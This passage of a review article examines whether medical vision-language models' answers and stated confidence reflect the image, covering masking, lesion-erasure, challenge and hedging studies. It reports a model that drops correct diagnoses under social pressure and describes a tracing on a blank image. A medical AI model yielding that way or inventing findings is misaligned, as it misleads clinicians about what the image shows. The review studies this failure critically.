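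Three radiologists took part in a reader study, but none of them saw the swapped films, so there is no direct human figure to compare with the 48% to 60%. Their accuracy on ordinary films gives a rough estimate, because a reader who doesn't know about the swap would read a swapped film like any other. Two of the radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding and half without, and got 86% and 82% right. At that accuracy, they would have changed more than 80% of their correct answers under an opposite-label swap. The eight systems scored 50% to 73% on the same films. The four that use the image reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the films that didn't have it. The radiologists had the advantage of larger images, 512 by 512 pixels compared with 224 by 224 for the systems.

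### Covering the finding

For 452 of the questions, the dataset includes a box that a radiologist drew around the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct "yes" answers turned into "no". MedGemma changed 33.5% of them, Gemma 29.8%, Qwen 17.5% and the vision-only reference 6.3%.

A black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and might change answers wherever it sits, so as a control, the study also blacked out a rectangle of the same size away from the finding. In the far corner of the image, it changed 3% to 10% of the three VLMs' correct answers. In a closer match, usually the mirrored position on the other side of the chest, it changed 10% to 15%. Most correct answers stayed the same even when the rectangle covered the region that was supposed to justify them. Covering that region did change more answers than covering another one, but for Qwen the margin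 over the matched position was only 4 points.

The radiologists' results are evidence against treating the answers that did not change when the box was covered as guesses. On the films with a finding in the reader study, covering the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The three VLMs fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image if a rectangle hid what they needed, and the rest of the image often contains enough evidence to do so. For example, fluid in the lungs from a failing heart usually shows on both sides, while a box covers one area. The boxes also often missed the main location of the finding. When two radiologists checked 120 of them, one judged that 58 covered it and the other judged that 47 did. Every covered film in the reader study also contained the finding, so a reader who noticed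 this could have kept answering "yes".

One of the two radiologists judged 50 of the boxes in the reader study accurate. On those films, covering the box changed 62.2% of that radiologist's correct answers and 24.4% of the other's, both well above their rates on all the films. But the range for the three VLMs widened to 18.9–35.9%, so at least one model's rate rose and at least one fell.

### Lower confidence where the finding matters

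Lotfinia and colleagues then compared the models' confidence in correct answers that changed when they covered the box with their confidence in those that didn't. Confidence here is the answer probability, calculated from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its first word, not a number the models stated. The table gives the average confidence in percent, with the number of answers in brackets.

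| System | Correct, changed when covered | Correct, unchanged when covered | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3 (57) | 93.5 (268) | 87.1 (892) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0 (125) | 99.7 (248) | 94.0 (1,065) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9 (105) | 99.7 (247) | 94.0 (777) |
| Vision-only reference | 68.7 (27) | 91.2 (403) | 80.7 (515) |

In every system that uses the image, answers that depended on the marked region had lower average confidence than answers that didn't. The study doesn't test these differences statistically, but a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the VLMs' gaps at about three to five times their standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain those gaps, even though some films appear more than once.

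There is a duller explanation, and it could account for much of the gap. An answer changes when its probability of "yes" drops below 50%, and an answer that starts close to 50% needs only a small push. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds:

$$\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and the answer changes when $\ell$ falls below zero. Suppose that covering the box lowers $\ell$ by 2 on every film. An answer at 82.3% starts at 1.54 and ends at −0.46, which is a probability of 39%, so it changes to "no". An answer at 93.5% starts at 2.67 and ends at 0.67, or 66%, so it stays "yes". The marked region contributed exactly as much to the second answer as to the first, but only the first counts as depending on it. Sorting answers by whether they change is therefore partly a way of sorting them by how confident they were to begin with.

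The vision-only reference supports this reading. It has no language prior, yet it has the widest gap in the table, 68.7 against 91.2, though the lower figure comes from only 27 answers. A habit of confident wording or a guess from the name of the finding can't explain that gap. The VLMs may show the same pattern for the same reason, so the gap alone is not evidence that language inflated their confidence.

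Obvious findings could also contribute. A very large effusion should make any reader confident, and it will often extend past the edges of the box. A confident answer that stays the same when the black rectangle covers the box would then be a sign of good reading. The radiologists rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, but the study uses these ratings only to measure how much the radiologists agreed with each other. It would be useful to know whether the ratings follow the same pattern.

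These results don't rule out the language prior as a source of the confidence. As one of two text-only controls, Lotfinia and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma without any image, and it averaged 92.6% confidence on its correct answers to the same 452 questions. Qwen, which was given the X-ray, averaged barely more, 93.5%, on the answers that didn't change when the finding was covered.

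The answer probabilities contain some information about the image. When the researchers compared films with and without the same finding, the image-using systems gave the film with the finding a higher probability of "yes" 66% to 76% of the time. But the probability doesn't show whether a particular answer rests on the marked region. A hospital that accepted only Qwen's answers above 90% would tend to discard the region-dependent ones first. Qwen's wrong answers had an average confidence of 87.1%, higher than the average for its correct answers that depended on the region. This comparison is loose because the wrong answers come from the whole question set and include many answers of "no".

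A fairer test would measure how far the probability falls when the region is removed, whether or not the answer changes. It would also help to remove the finding without leaving a black rectangle.

### Erasing the lesion

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) dealt with the second problem by inpainting, in which software fills a selected area to match its surroundings. They erased lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain MRIs. For each image they also made a control edit, using the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. They then asked nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same yes/no question about each version. A model could answer "present" or "absent", refer the case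 to a person, or ask for a better image.

Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

$$\mathrm{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

A model counts as denying the lesion if it answers "absent" or refers the case. A model that denies every erased lesion and no intact one scores 1. A model that always reports a lesion, or always answers "absent", scores 0 because its two terms are equal. A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing also scores 0. The control edit is included because of this last case, since inpainting leaves traces that software can detect.

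Results for four of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Correct on images with the lesion | Reported the finding after erasure | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

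Gemini 4 Argon has the best ESG of the nine models and Gemini 3.8 Flash has the worst, but their accuracy on images with a lesion differs by less than one percentage point. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference in ESG.

Gurram and colleagues also replaced 183 of the images with a plain gray one. None of the nine models reported a finding on the gray images, and every model asked for a better image. On the erased versions of the same 183 cases, the models reported the finding 42% to 57% of the time.

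This is a serious limitation of blank-image tests. The question alone did not produce these models' answers, so they came from something left in the picture after the lesion was erased, perhaps the organ, an instrument, the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion. Gurram and colleagues could not determine which. A model's refusal to read a blank image is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a real scan. Its confidence could likewise fall sharply on a gray rectangle but stay the same when only the lesion is erased.

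The main weakness of this test is that the erasures were often incomplete. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 of them, mixed with other images and without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding on 16. Some of the models' reports were therefore probably correct readings of what the inpainting left behind. For example, a brain tumor pushes aside the tissue around it, and filling in the tumor doesn't move that tissue back. On those 16 images, the nine models reported the finding 64.6% of the time. On the other 20, they reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Incomplete erasure explains some of the effect but not all of it. However, 20 images is a small sample, only one specialist judged each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is a co-author of the study.

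The wording of the question also matters. About half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and "yes" can be correct if the image contains one other than the erased finding. In colonoscopy, the models reported 52% of erased polyps when the question was general and 27% when it asked about a polyp. Across all image types, the models still reported the erased finding in 38% to 54% of images when the question named it. Three of the models were also tested on 150 of the cases with a prompt that urged caution, a prompt with worked examples and the highest reasoning setting. They still reported erased findings in 37% to 66% of those cases.

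Doctors don't work with erased images, and Gurram and colleagues warn against treating these rates as clinical error rates. They also tested three of the models on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from a single colonoscopy video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. The equivalent of the ESG was 0.32 to 0.47, close to the results for the erased images, but for a different reason. The models found only 64% to 71% of the polyps, so missed polyps account for much of the shortfall.

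These rates don't measure how confident the models were. Still, each model reported the finding on around half of the erased images, when it could have referred the case or asked for a better image.

### Challenging the answer

A doctor can't easily test a model by erasing a lesion from the image, but can ask the model whether it is sure. If models defended an answer more firmly when it came from the image, asking would be a simple check that works with any product. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tried this on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with five options and an image such as an ECG, an X-ray or a photograph of skin. An unnamed leading commercial model answered each question once with the real image and once with a white rectangle of the same size. They then challenged each answer for up to ten turns. The earlier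 answer and the objections stayed in the conversation, unlike in stability tests that ask the same question several times from scratch.

The mild challenge was "Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully." After one such challenge, the model changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. The stronger challenge claimed that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a different option. The model then changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Answers given without an image were thus not meaningfully easier to overturn, and under the mild challenge they were, if anything, slightly harder. Over ten turns, the model changed its answer once in response to the invented specialists, always to the option they supposedly favored, and rarely changed it again. Under the mild challenge, it changed its answer 7.4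 times on average.

The main difficulty is that the model may not use an image it is given. In earlier runs, it had answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly both with and without the image, so the text was enough for those. If the model relied on the text both times, its answers should be equally fragile in both conditions, and this wouldn't show how firmly it holds an answer that does come from the image. Only four questions strictly needed the image. With the real image, the model abandoned its correct answer to all four at the first challenge, whichever challenge it was. One of them showed an ECG, on which the model described the ST segment as raised, correctly diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart, and gave reasons why it could not be the back wall. After being told about the three specialists, it described the same segment as lowered and switched to the back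 wall. Four questions are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen.

The measurements also have limits. With the real image, the invented specialists already overturned 94.4% of the first model's answers, so the rate could rise by less than six points with a blank image. A second model gave way much less often, 34.2% of the time with the image and 36.8% without it, which suggests that the similarity isn't only a ceiling effect. But Felizzi and colleagues ran that model only on the 38 questions that the first model could answer from text. When they repeated the unchallenged round with identical settings, the first model gave different answers on 3 to 5 of the 60 questions. They also had not decided in advance how large a difference would count as meaningful.

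They report that 99 of 100 changed answers on the 38 text-answerable questions went from right to wrong, and conclude that challenging the model is harmful. But the model started out right on nearly all of those questions, so almost any lasting change had to be from right to wrong. The figure shows that a bare "are you sure?" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but not what happens on average when a doctor challenges answers that may be right or wrong.

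The model's comments about the image were more informative than its firmness, but it rarely acted on them. When shown the white rectangle, it remarked that the image was blank or unusable on 35 of the 60 questions, but still chose an answer on 29 of those. Felizzi and colleagues call these answers confident, meaning that the model committed to an option. They did not collect a confidence percentage. The instructions allowed the model to abstain, although a five-option exam question invites a choice. A doctor who reads the whole reply would see the remark, but the model can contradict it under further questioning. On the blank version of the ECG question, the model first said that the image was empty. When asked whether it was sure, it replied that it could now make out a tracing and described an irregular rhythm. Two turns later it conceded that it had perhaps tried to see something that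 wasn't there, and then picked another answer.

Both challenges apply social pressure and offer no evidence about the image. Felizzi and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which the challenger makes a false claim that the image can disprove, such as ST elevation on an ECG that has none. A model that relies on the image should reject the claim when shown the ECG. Without the ECG, it should have no grounds to do so. They have not run this test, which would need clinicians to write and check a claim for each image.

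## Why does stated confidence come loose from the image?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model's confidence fails to reflect the image, and more than one may be true. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and the most detailed evidence comes from pictures of recolored fruit rather than medical images.

### Questions that suggest their own answers

A model can learn which answer usually follows a question and ignore the image. Researchers knew about this problem in visual question answering long before anyone applied the task to radiology. In 2016, Agrawal and colleagues reported that models could keep nearly all their accuracy when noise replaced the images. Two years later they released VQA-CP, a reshuffled dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test.

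Medical data can lead to the same shortcut. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, point out that a collection drawn from a few hospitals can pair a certain phrasing with "yes" almost every time. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a version of MedGemma that never received the X-rays on 452 questions about findings that a radiologist had boxed. It scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B with the X-rays. The score was high because the finding was present in all 452 cases and the text-only model answers "yes" to nearly everything, so it isn't evidence of medical knowledge hidden in the wording. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, the same model scored 46.4%, worse than always answering "no".

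Zafar and colleagues built a framework that divides accuracy into a visual part and a part that comes from shortcuts in the text. They ask each question with the real image, a blank gray image, the real image cut into shuffled patches, a similar image with a different correct answer, and no image. They count the drop in accuracy from the real image to the shuffled one as the visual part. On 400 closed questions from four medical datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 56.5% with the real images and 43.8% with the shuffled ones, so the visual part was about 13 points.

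The other 44 points shouldn't be called a shortcut, because blind guessing would also score about 44%. Closed questions in three of the four datasets are mostly yes/no, and those in the fourth, PMC-VQA, have four options. On these questions the model has little visual skill and hardly any useful language prior. The same problem affects the paper's finding that swapping in a similar image lowers scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The model starts only 13 points above guessing on the medical questions, so its score has little room to fall.

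Rare anatomy gives better evidence that expectations can override a clear image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 ordinary images, and tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on simple questions about them. Mean accuracy was 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on the rare variants. Three medical students dropped only from 91% to 83%, so the rare images weren't much harder to read. The models' wrong answers also tended to describe normal anatomy. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases.

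When Mayer and colleagues offered "Unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for 2.5% of the rare images and 3.1% of the ordinary ones, even though they made more errors on the rare ones. Scaling Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on rare anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Some of this bias may be visual, since image encoders also train mostly on hands with five fingers. But reversing the language prior reversed the accuracy gap, so language must be at least part of the cause.

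### One number for two kinds of mistake

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a chest X-ray shows heart failure. The model has to read the film and then draw a conclusion from what it read. If the reading has a 90% chance of being right, and the conclusion has a 60% chance of being right given a correct reading, the model's confidence in its answer should be about 54%, assuming that a misreading always leads to a wrong answer. If the two figures were swapped, its confidence should still be about 54%. That number alone therefore can't tell a radiologist whether to question the reasoning, as in the first case, or look at the film again, as in the second.

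Xiao and colleagues argue that this conflation is a basic flaw in training one confidence score against right and wrong answers, and that the language prior then tends to mask any visual uncertainty. The logic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much miscalibration the conflation explains. In their tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, the strongest method with a single score cut the average ECE from 0.42 to 0.17, and their own method, which trains separate scores for perception and reasoning, cut it to 0.10. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require separate scores. Many of those benchmarks also require long chains of mathematical reasoning, whereas answering "Is there an effusion?" is nearly all perception, so the conflation should matter less there than for a diagnosis.

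It is also difficult to separate the two kinds of error after the fact. Mayer and colleagues asked two models to draw a box around each structure they were supposed to count, and the gap between ordinary and rare anatomy persisted. This suggests that the models weren't simply miscounting structures they had located correctly. But they generate the boxes as text, just like the answers, so the same expectations could have shaped both.

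### The number is more text

A model generates its percentage the way it generates any other text, so nothing forces the number to match the answer probability or anything else inside the model. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) note that the percentage also depends on the wording of the prompt and the required format.

To test what information the stated confidence leaves out, they trained two small models on the SLAKE radiology questions, froze them, and compared several ways of detecting errors in the same answers. One was a set of small classifiers that take as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, on SLAKE and averaged over six other medical datasets.

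| Source of confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | MedGemma-1.5-4B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-2B, other datasets | MedGemma-1.5-4B, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| True-or-false self-check | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Classifiers on hidden states | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The classifiers behind the 0.95 were trained on SLAKE questions with known outcomes, so they may have learned which kinds of SLAKE question these models tend to get wrong. An outsider could learn that too, so the 0.95 doesn't prove that the models detect errors they don't report. The right-hand columns, which cover unfamiliar datasets, are a fairer guide. There, the hidden states still contain information about errors that the stated confidence lacks, but only a modest amount.

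The usual explanation for the high numbers is that models imitate people, and people who attach a percentage to an answer tend to be sure of it. That is plausible, but none of these studies traces the numbers back to the training text. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2026) show that overconfidence is general, finding it in three model families at sizes from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Changing the prompt didn't resolve it. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the raw confidence to the accuracy observed at that level, worked better. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but can't make the number any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

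### Rewards for being right

Many recent models go through a round of reinforcement learning in which software checks each answer against a key. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer then gets an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of eight answers are right, every wrong one gets an advantage of −1, whether its stated confidence was 95% or 40%. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, identify this equal penalty for confident and hesitant mistakes as the structural problem.

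For the answer probability it's worse, because the reward pushes it up. Take a set of hazy films on which "effusion" is right 60% of the time, and suppose the model can't tell them apart. If it answers "effusion" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. The best policy is to answer "effusion" every time, with an answer probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. Ordinary supervised training on the same films maximizes $0.6\ln p+0.4\ln(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.6$, exactly the calibrated value.

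Experiments on text-only models fit this arithmetic. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO improves accuracy more than supervised training does, but leaves models overconfident and much less well calibrated. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

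The best medical evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared two models before and after GRPO training. Training raised accuracy on SLAKE by about 20 points for both. Before training, the models' stated confidence values were poorly calibrated but spread out. Afterwards, most were near the maximum. On the six other datasets, the AUROC of stated confidence for detecting errors fell from 0.70 to 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.59 to 0.50 for MedGemma. The reward doesn't score stated confidence directly, so it isn't obvious why it rose. Correct answers may have come with slightly higher confidence to begin with, in which case rewarding them would also have reinforced high stated confidence.

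Both models are small and trained on a single dataset, so this doesn't establish how large commercial models behave. Cui and colleagues report ECEs of 0.32 to 0.35 on clean images for three other VLMs, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after GRPO. Their comparison starts from models that already had this training, so it can't show how much of the error the rewards caused. Some evidence points the other way. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found a smaller mismatch in models that reason with images, which are commonly trained with reinforcement learning.

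Correctness rewards may also strengthen the language prior, because a lucky guess from the wording gets the same reward as a careful reading of the image. Zafar and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with GRPO on medical questions with images. Its accuracy with real images was 58.8%, barely above the original's 56.5%, but without any image it rose from 34.5% to 54.8%. Some of that rise probably isn't due to a stronger prior. Guessing would give 44%, so the original's 34.5% suggests that it often gave no usable answer when the image was missing, and GRPO may have taught it to always pick one. Still, 54.8% is well above guessing. The training questions came from PMC-VQA, one of the four test datasets, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that dataset.

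### What happens between the pixels and the answer

Researchers study how a model's priors compete with an image by using pictures that contradict common knowledge. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recolored everyday objects, such as making a strawberry blue. They then applied the model's final output step to the hidden states partway through the network to see what the model would answer if processing stopped there.

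When asked "What color is this strawberry?", three models gave the color in the picture more than 80% of the time. When asked what color most strawberries are, they often still gave the color in the picture, although the right answer was "red". In LLaVA-Next, "red" gained probability through the middle and late layers before "blue", the color in the picture, overtook it near the end. So the image can override a model's prior knowledge even when the question calls for that knowledge.

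Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, went further and switched off attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the sequence to another. Disabling 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed 68% to 96% of the "usual color" answers to the color in the picture. When the question was about the picture itself, disabling the same heads changed at most 7.5% of the answers. These models seem to use the image by default, with a few heads, mostly in the second half of the network, adding the prior. But the questions that activated those heads explicitly asked for general knowledge, so the same heads may not be responsible when a prior affects the answer to a question that doesn't ask for it.

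In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) study priors that affect a model's answer even when the prompt doesn't invoke them. They compared hidden states for a blue banana and a yellow one in ten VLMs. In most of the models, the states differed about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue". They conclude that the models encoded the color but the prior overrode it. They also report that the final gap between the two answers' scores predicts which one the model gives, but this is nearly circular because the scores are what the model uses to choose its answer.

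*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) is the broadest study, covering eleven open models. It used only conflicts in which the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. When shown the image, the models gave the answer it supported 64% to 82% of the time. They did so less often when the image was blurred or when their prior for the expected answer was stronger, and the two effects were additive in log-odds. Together, these effects explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so they describe a tendency but can't predict a model's answer for a particular image. In most of the models, disabling 20 attention heads switched 4% to 25% of the image-based answers to the expected answer. Amplifying the heads recovered the image-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its prior.

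The blur result matters most for confidence. As the picture gets worse, these models shift toward the answer they would most likely give without it. This is reasonable, since poor evidence justifies relying more on what is usually true. But a reader can't tell whether "no effusion" came from a clear film or from the fact that most films have no effusion, and the model may attach the same confidence to both.

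None of these four studies used medical images or asked the models how confident they were. The closest medical work is *MedProb* (2026), which trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of VLMs to answer medical questions. On the pathology questions of PathVQA, classifiers on the last ten layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 82%, while the model scored 62% when prompted. On VQA-RAD the gap was smaller, at 76% to 71%. Trained classifiers can learn patterns specific to a dataset, which a prompted model can't do, so the model probably has less unreported information than these gaps suggest.

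The fruit results also may not apply directly to radiology, because a recolored banana fills the picture, while a small effusion may occupy only a few visual tokens. Even the vision-only reference of Lotfinia and colleagues had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on films with and without the finding) of just 68.5%. The VLMs that used the image scored between 62.3% and 68.5%. Poor perception alone therefore probably causes many of the errors on chest X-rays, without a prior overriding a clear visual signal.

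### Which way each cause pushes

Rewards based only on correctness push the model's answer probability toward certainty. This can explain confident errors but little else. For example, it doesn't explain why a model would hedge about an obvious finding.

Language priors would cause confident errors in unusual patients, which matches the rare-anatomy results. They can also cause needless hedging when a finding is plain but unexpected, because the prior can lower the model's confidence in the correct answer without changing the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next favored the color in the picture over the alternative by only 0.6 to 1.0 in log-odds. If those were the only two possible answers, the models would give a probability of 65% to 73% to a color that anyone could see. Two other models had margins of 3.2 to 5.7, which correspond to 96% or more.

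A single confidence number that covers both perception and reasoning can make a model's reading of the image look less or more reliable than it is. The model may detect a large effusion but give 50% confidence because the cause is unclear, and a reader could take that number as doubt about the effusion. Or it may misread the film and then report high confidence because the conclusion follows easily from the misreading.

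The writing habits a model learns can raise or lower its stated confidence, depending on the training text. They seem to raise it when the model gives percentages, but may well lower it when the model writes reports, because radiologists hedge often, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the image. There is much less evidence of needless hedging overall, but almost all of these experiments were designed to find overconfidence. The margins above come from pictures of bananas and other everyday objects.

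## Do hedging words in generated reports follow the image?

Readers of a radiology report usually have to judge how sure its writer was from phrases such as "may represent" and "cannot exclude". Models learn these phrases from radiologists, so whether a model's hedges follow the image depends partly on what radiologists mean by the phrases and how closely radiologists' own hedging follows the image.

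### What a hedge can mean

In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched the 276,778 reports of MIMIC-CXR for 35 hedging terms. They found 155,542 uses, a little over one for every two reports. Almost half of these uses were "likely", "may" or "appears".

These words don't all express doubt about the image. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, gathered 2,066 hedged findings from 1,473 reports in the same collection, and the most common hedge was "or". A radiologist who writes that an opacity may be edema or infection can see the opacity and is unsure only of its cause. "Trace effusions are difficult to exclude" mostly describes the limits of chest X-rays, which can miss very small amounts of fluid. "Given the clinical presentation, pneumonia must be suspected" is based on the patient's symptoms, which aren't available to a model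 that receives only the film. "Appears" often expresses no doubt, as when a radiologist notes that the lungs appear clear.

Hedging also depends heavily on the finding. In these reports, radiologists hedged 49% of statements about pneumonia, 14% of those about pleural effusion, and 1% of those about pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

### Putting a number on "cannot be excluded"

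Rabaey and colleagues built their scale for converting phrases to probabilities by asking which of two sentences expresses more certainty that the finding is present. This is easier than asking doctors to give each phrase a probability, and they cite two earlier studies, from 2000 and 2019, as evidence that radiologists' estimates vary too widely to be reliable.

Four language models answered this question for every pairing of 42 common hedges, ten times per pair with different example sentences, which makes 34,440 comparisons. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, then converted each phrase's wins and losses into a score $\mu$. "Less likely" came last with 7.07 and "most likely" came first with 43.44. Two radiologists read ten example sentences for each of these two phrases and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. Their averages were 0.17 and 0.84, and an S-shaped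 curve through those two points gives a probability for every score in between:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089(\mu-24.89)}}$$

The language models rate a new sentence by comparing it with sentences already in the ranking, so the rating depends on the context as well as the hedge. On Rabaey and colleagues' scale, "suggesting" scores 0.51 in a sentence about overinflated lungs suggesting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but 0.10 in "No radiographic findings suggesting pneumonia", mostly because of the "no".

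Two radiologists and four doctors who receive such reports then judged 50 pairs of phrases. They agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The two general practitioners agreed on 66% and 82%. So the doctors only partly agree even on the order of the phrases, and a doctor who reads "suggesting" may infer more or less certainty than the radiologist intended.

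The resulting probabilities describe how two radiologists interpret the wording, so a value of 0.84 means they think "most likely" conveys a probability of about 84%. Checking whether the finding was present in 84% of the patients would require CT scans or follow-up. Rabaey and colleagues also dropped "difficult to assess" from their list because it concerns visual limitations more than uncertainty, although it would have been one of the most useful phrases for comparing a report's hedges with the image.

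Omissions also make reports uncertain. A radiologist may write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart, and a reader can't tell whether the heart was normal or just went unmentioned. For 14 diagnoses, Rabaey and colleagues had experts list the signs that usually accompany them, and added 4,761 such signs to the structured data. They gave each added sign the probability of its diagnosis, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This could do harm when a model is trained on images, because someone who writes "probable pneumonia" has often seen an opacity clearly and doubts only the explanation. If the report doesn't mention the opacity separately, the rule labels it as only probable too.

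### How radiologists hedge when they think aloud

The largest human baseline is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), in which 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talked through their reasoning while reading chest X-rays and traced where they were looking with the cursor. About 61% of the 103,592 readings, which cover 50,312 images, contain at least one hedge.

The radiologists' hedging followed the image to some extent. They hedged in 84.1% of readings of technically poor films and 44.2% of readings of good ones. They also hedged more when there were more findings, in 51.4% of readings with none and over 70% of readings with four or more. Some of that second increase may be due to the counting method, because a single "likely" makes the whole reading count as hedged, and a reading that covers more findings has more places for one.

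Sharma and colleagues then compared each reading with the hospital radiologist's original report. They found that 54.3% of readings were consistent, meaning that they were confident and agreed with the report, or hedged and disagreed with it. They also give the shares for the two mismatches. The two consistent cells in this table follow from those shares and the overall hedging rate, if hedging means the same thing in both analyses.

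| | Agreed with the original report | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident reading | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| Hedged reading | 22.7% | 37.9% |

The 54.3% consistency is only slightly higher than the 52% or so expected if hedging and agreement were unrelated. Confident readings agreed with the report 42% of the time and hedged ones 37% of the time, so a hedge was a very weak sign of whether a reading would match the report. A finding can also score well on this measure because readers often hedge about it and disagree about it. Pneumonia had the highest consistency, 61.1%, although readers hedged in 78.1% of the readings that mentioned it and named only 37.4% of the pneumonias in the original reports.

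This doesn't prove that the radiologists' confidence was misplaced, because a reading that disagrees with one report can still be right. The report is a single radiologist's opinion and may draw on information that isn't in the film. Two people can also see the same shadow and label it differently, one as "pneumonia" and the other as "consolidation". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between readers was 0.90 for pleural effusion but only 0.30 for pneumonia, and Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to vague labels.

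For pneumothorax, the readers agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.92) but mentioned only 55.4% of the cases in the original reports. If several readers agree with each other and not with the report, the report may be the one that's wrong. (The evidence is a bit shaky, since the same paper also puts disagreement between readers on pneumothorax at 37.6% in a sample of 300 images.)

The comparison wasn't fully independent either. The original report became available in a side panel after about two minutes, and the median reading took more than five, so some readers may have changed their minds or their wording after looking at it. The result also depends on how strict the definition of agreement is. In a separate analysis of how the readers searched the images, 68% to 78% of readings matched the report.

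A model that copied these radiologists perfectly would therefore hedge more on poor-quality films, which is desirable. But its hedges would be little help in judging whether its reading matched the report for a particular patient.

### Teaching a model to hedge about a region

*CURV* (2025) tries to link each hedge to a place in the image. It trains the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in three stages. The first stage uses 112,111 examples that pair hedged phrases from reports with boxes around the anatomy they describe. One example pairs a box over the lower left lung with the text "Bilateral nodular opacities that most likely represent nipple shadows." The model learns to draw the box, name the region and write the phrase.

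The second stage uses 2,000 reports in which a language model has added a reasoning section between the findings and the conclusion. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which *CURV* rewards the model for medical terms that match the radiologist's report, for its uncertainty expressions, and for a conclusion that follows from the findings.

Training mainly improved the content of the reports. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in a draft, and the relations between them, match the radiologist's report, with 100 as a perfect score. The score rose from 4.7 for the original model to 19.5 after training, compared with 13.1 for a larger model fine-tuned on chest X-rays. A language model's ratings of the uncertainty wording also improved during training. But a score for matching text can't measure whether hedged findings turn out to be wrong more often than flatly stated ones, which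 a doctor needs to know.

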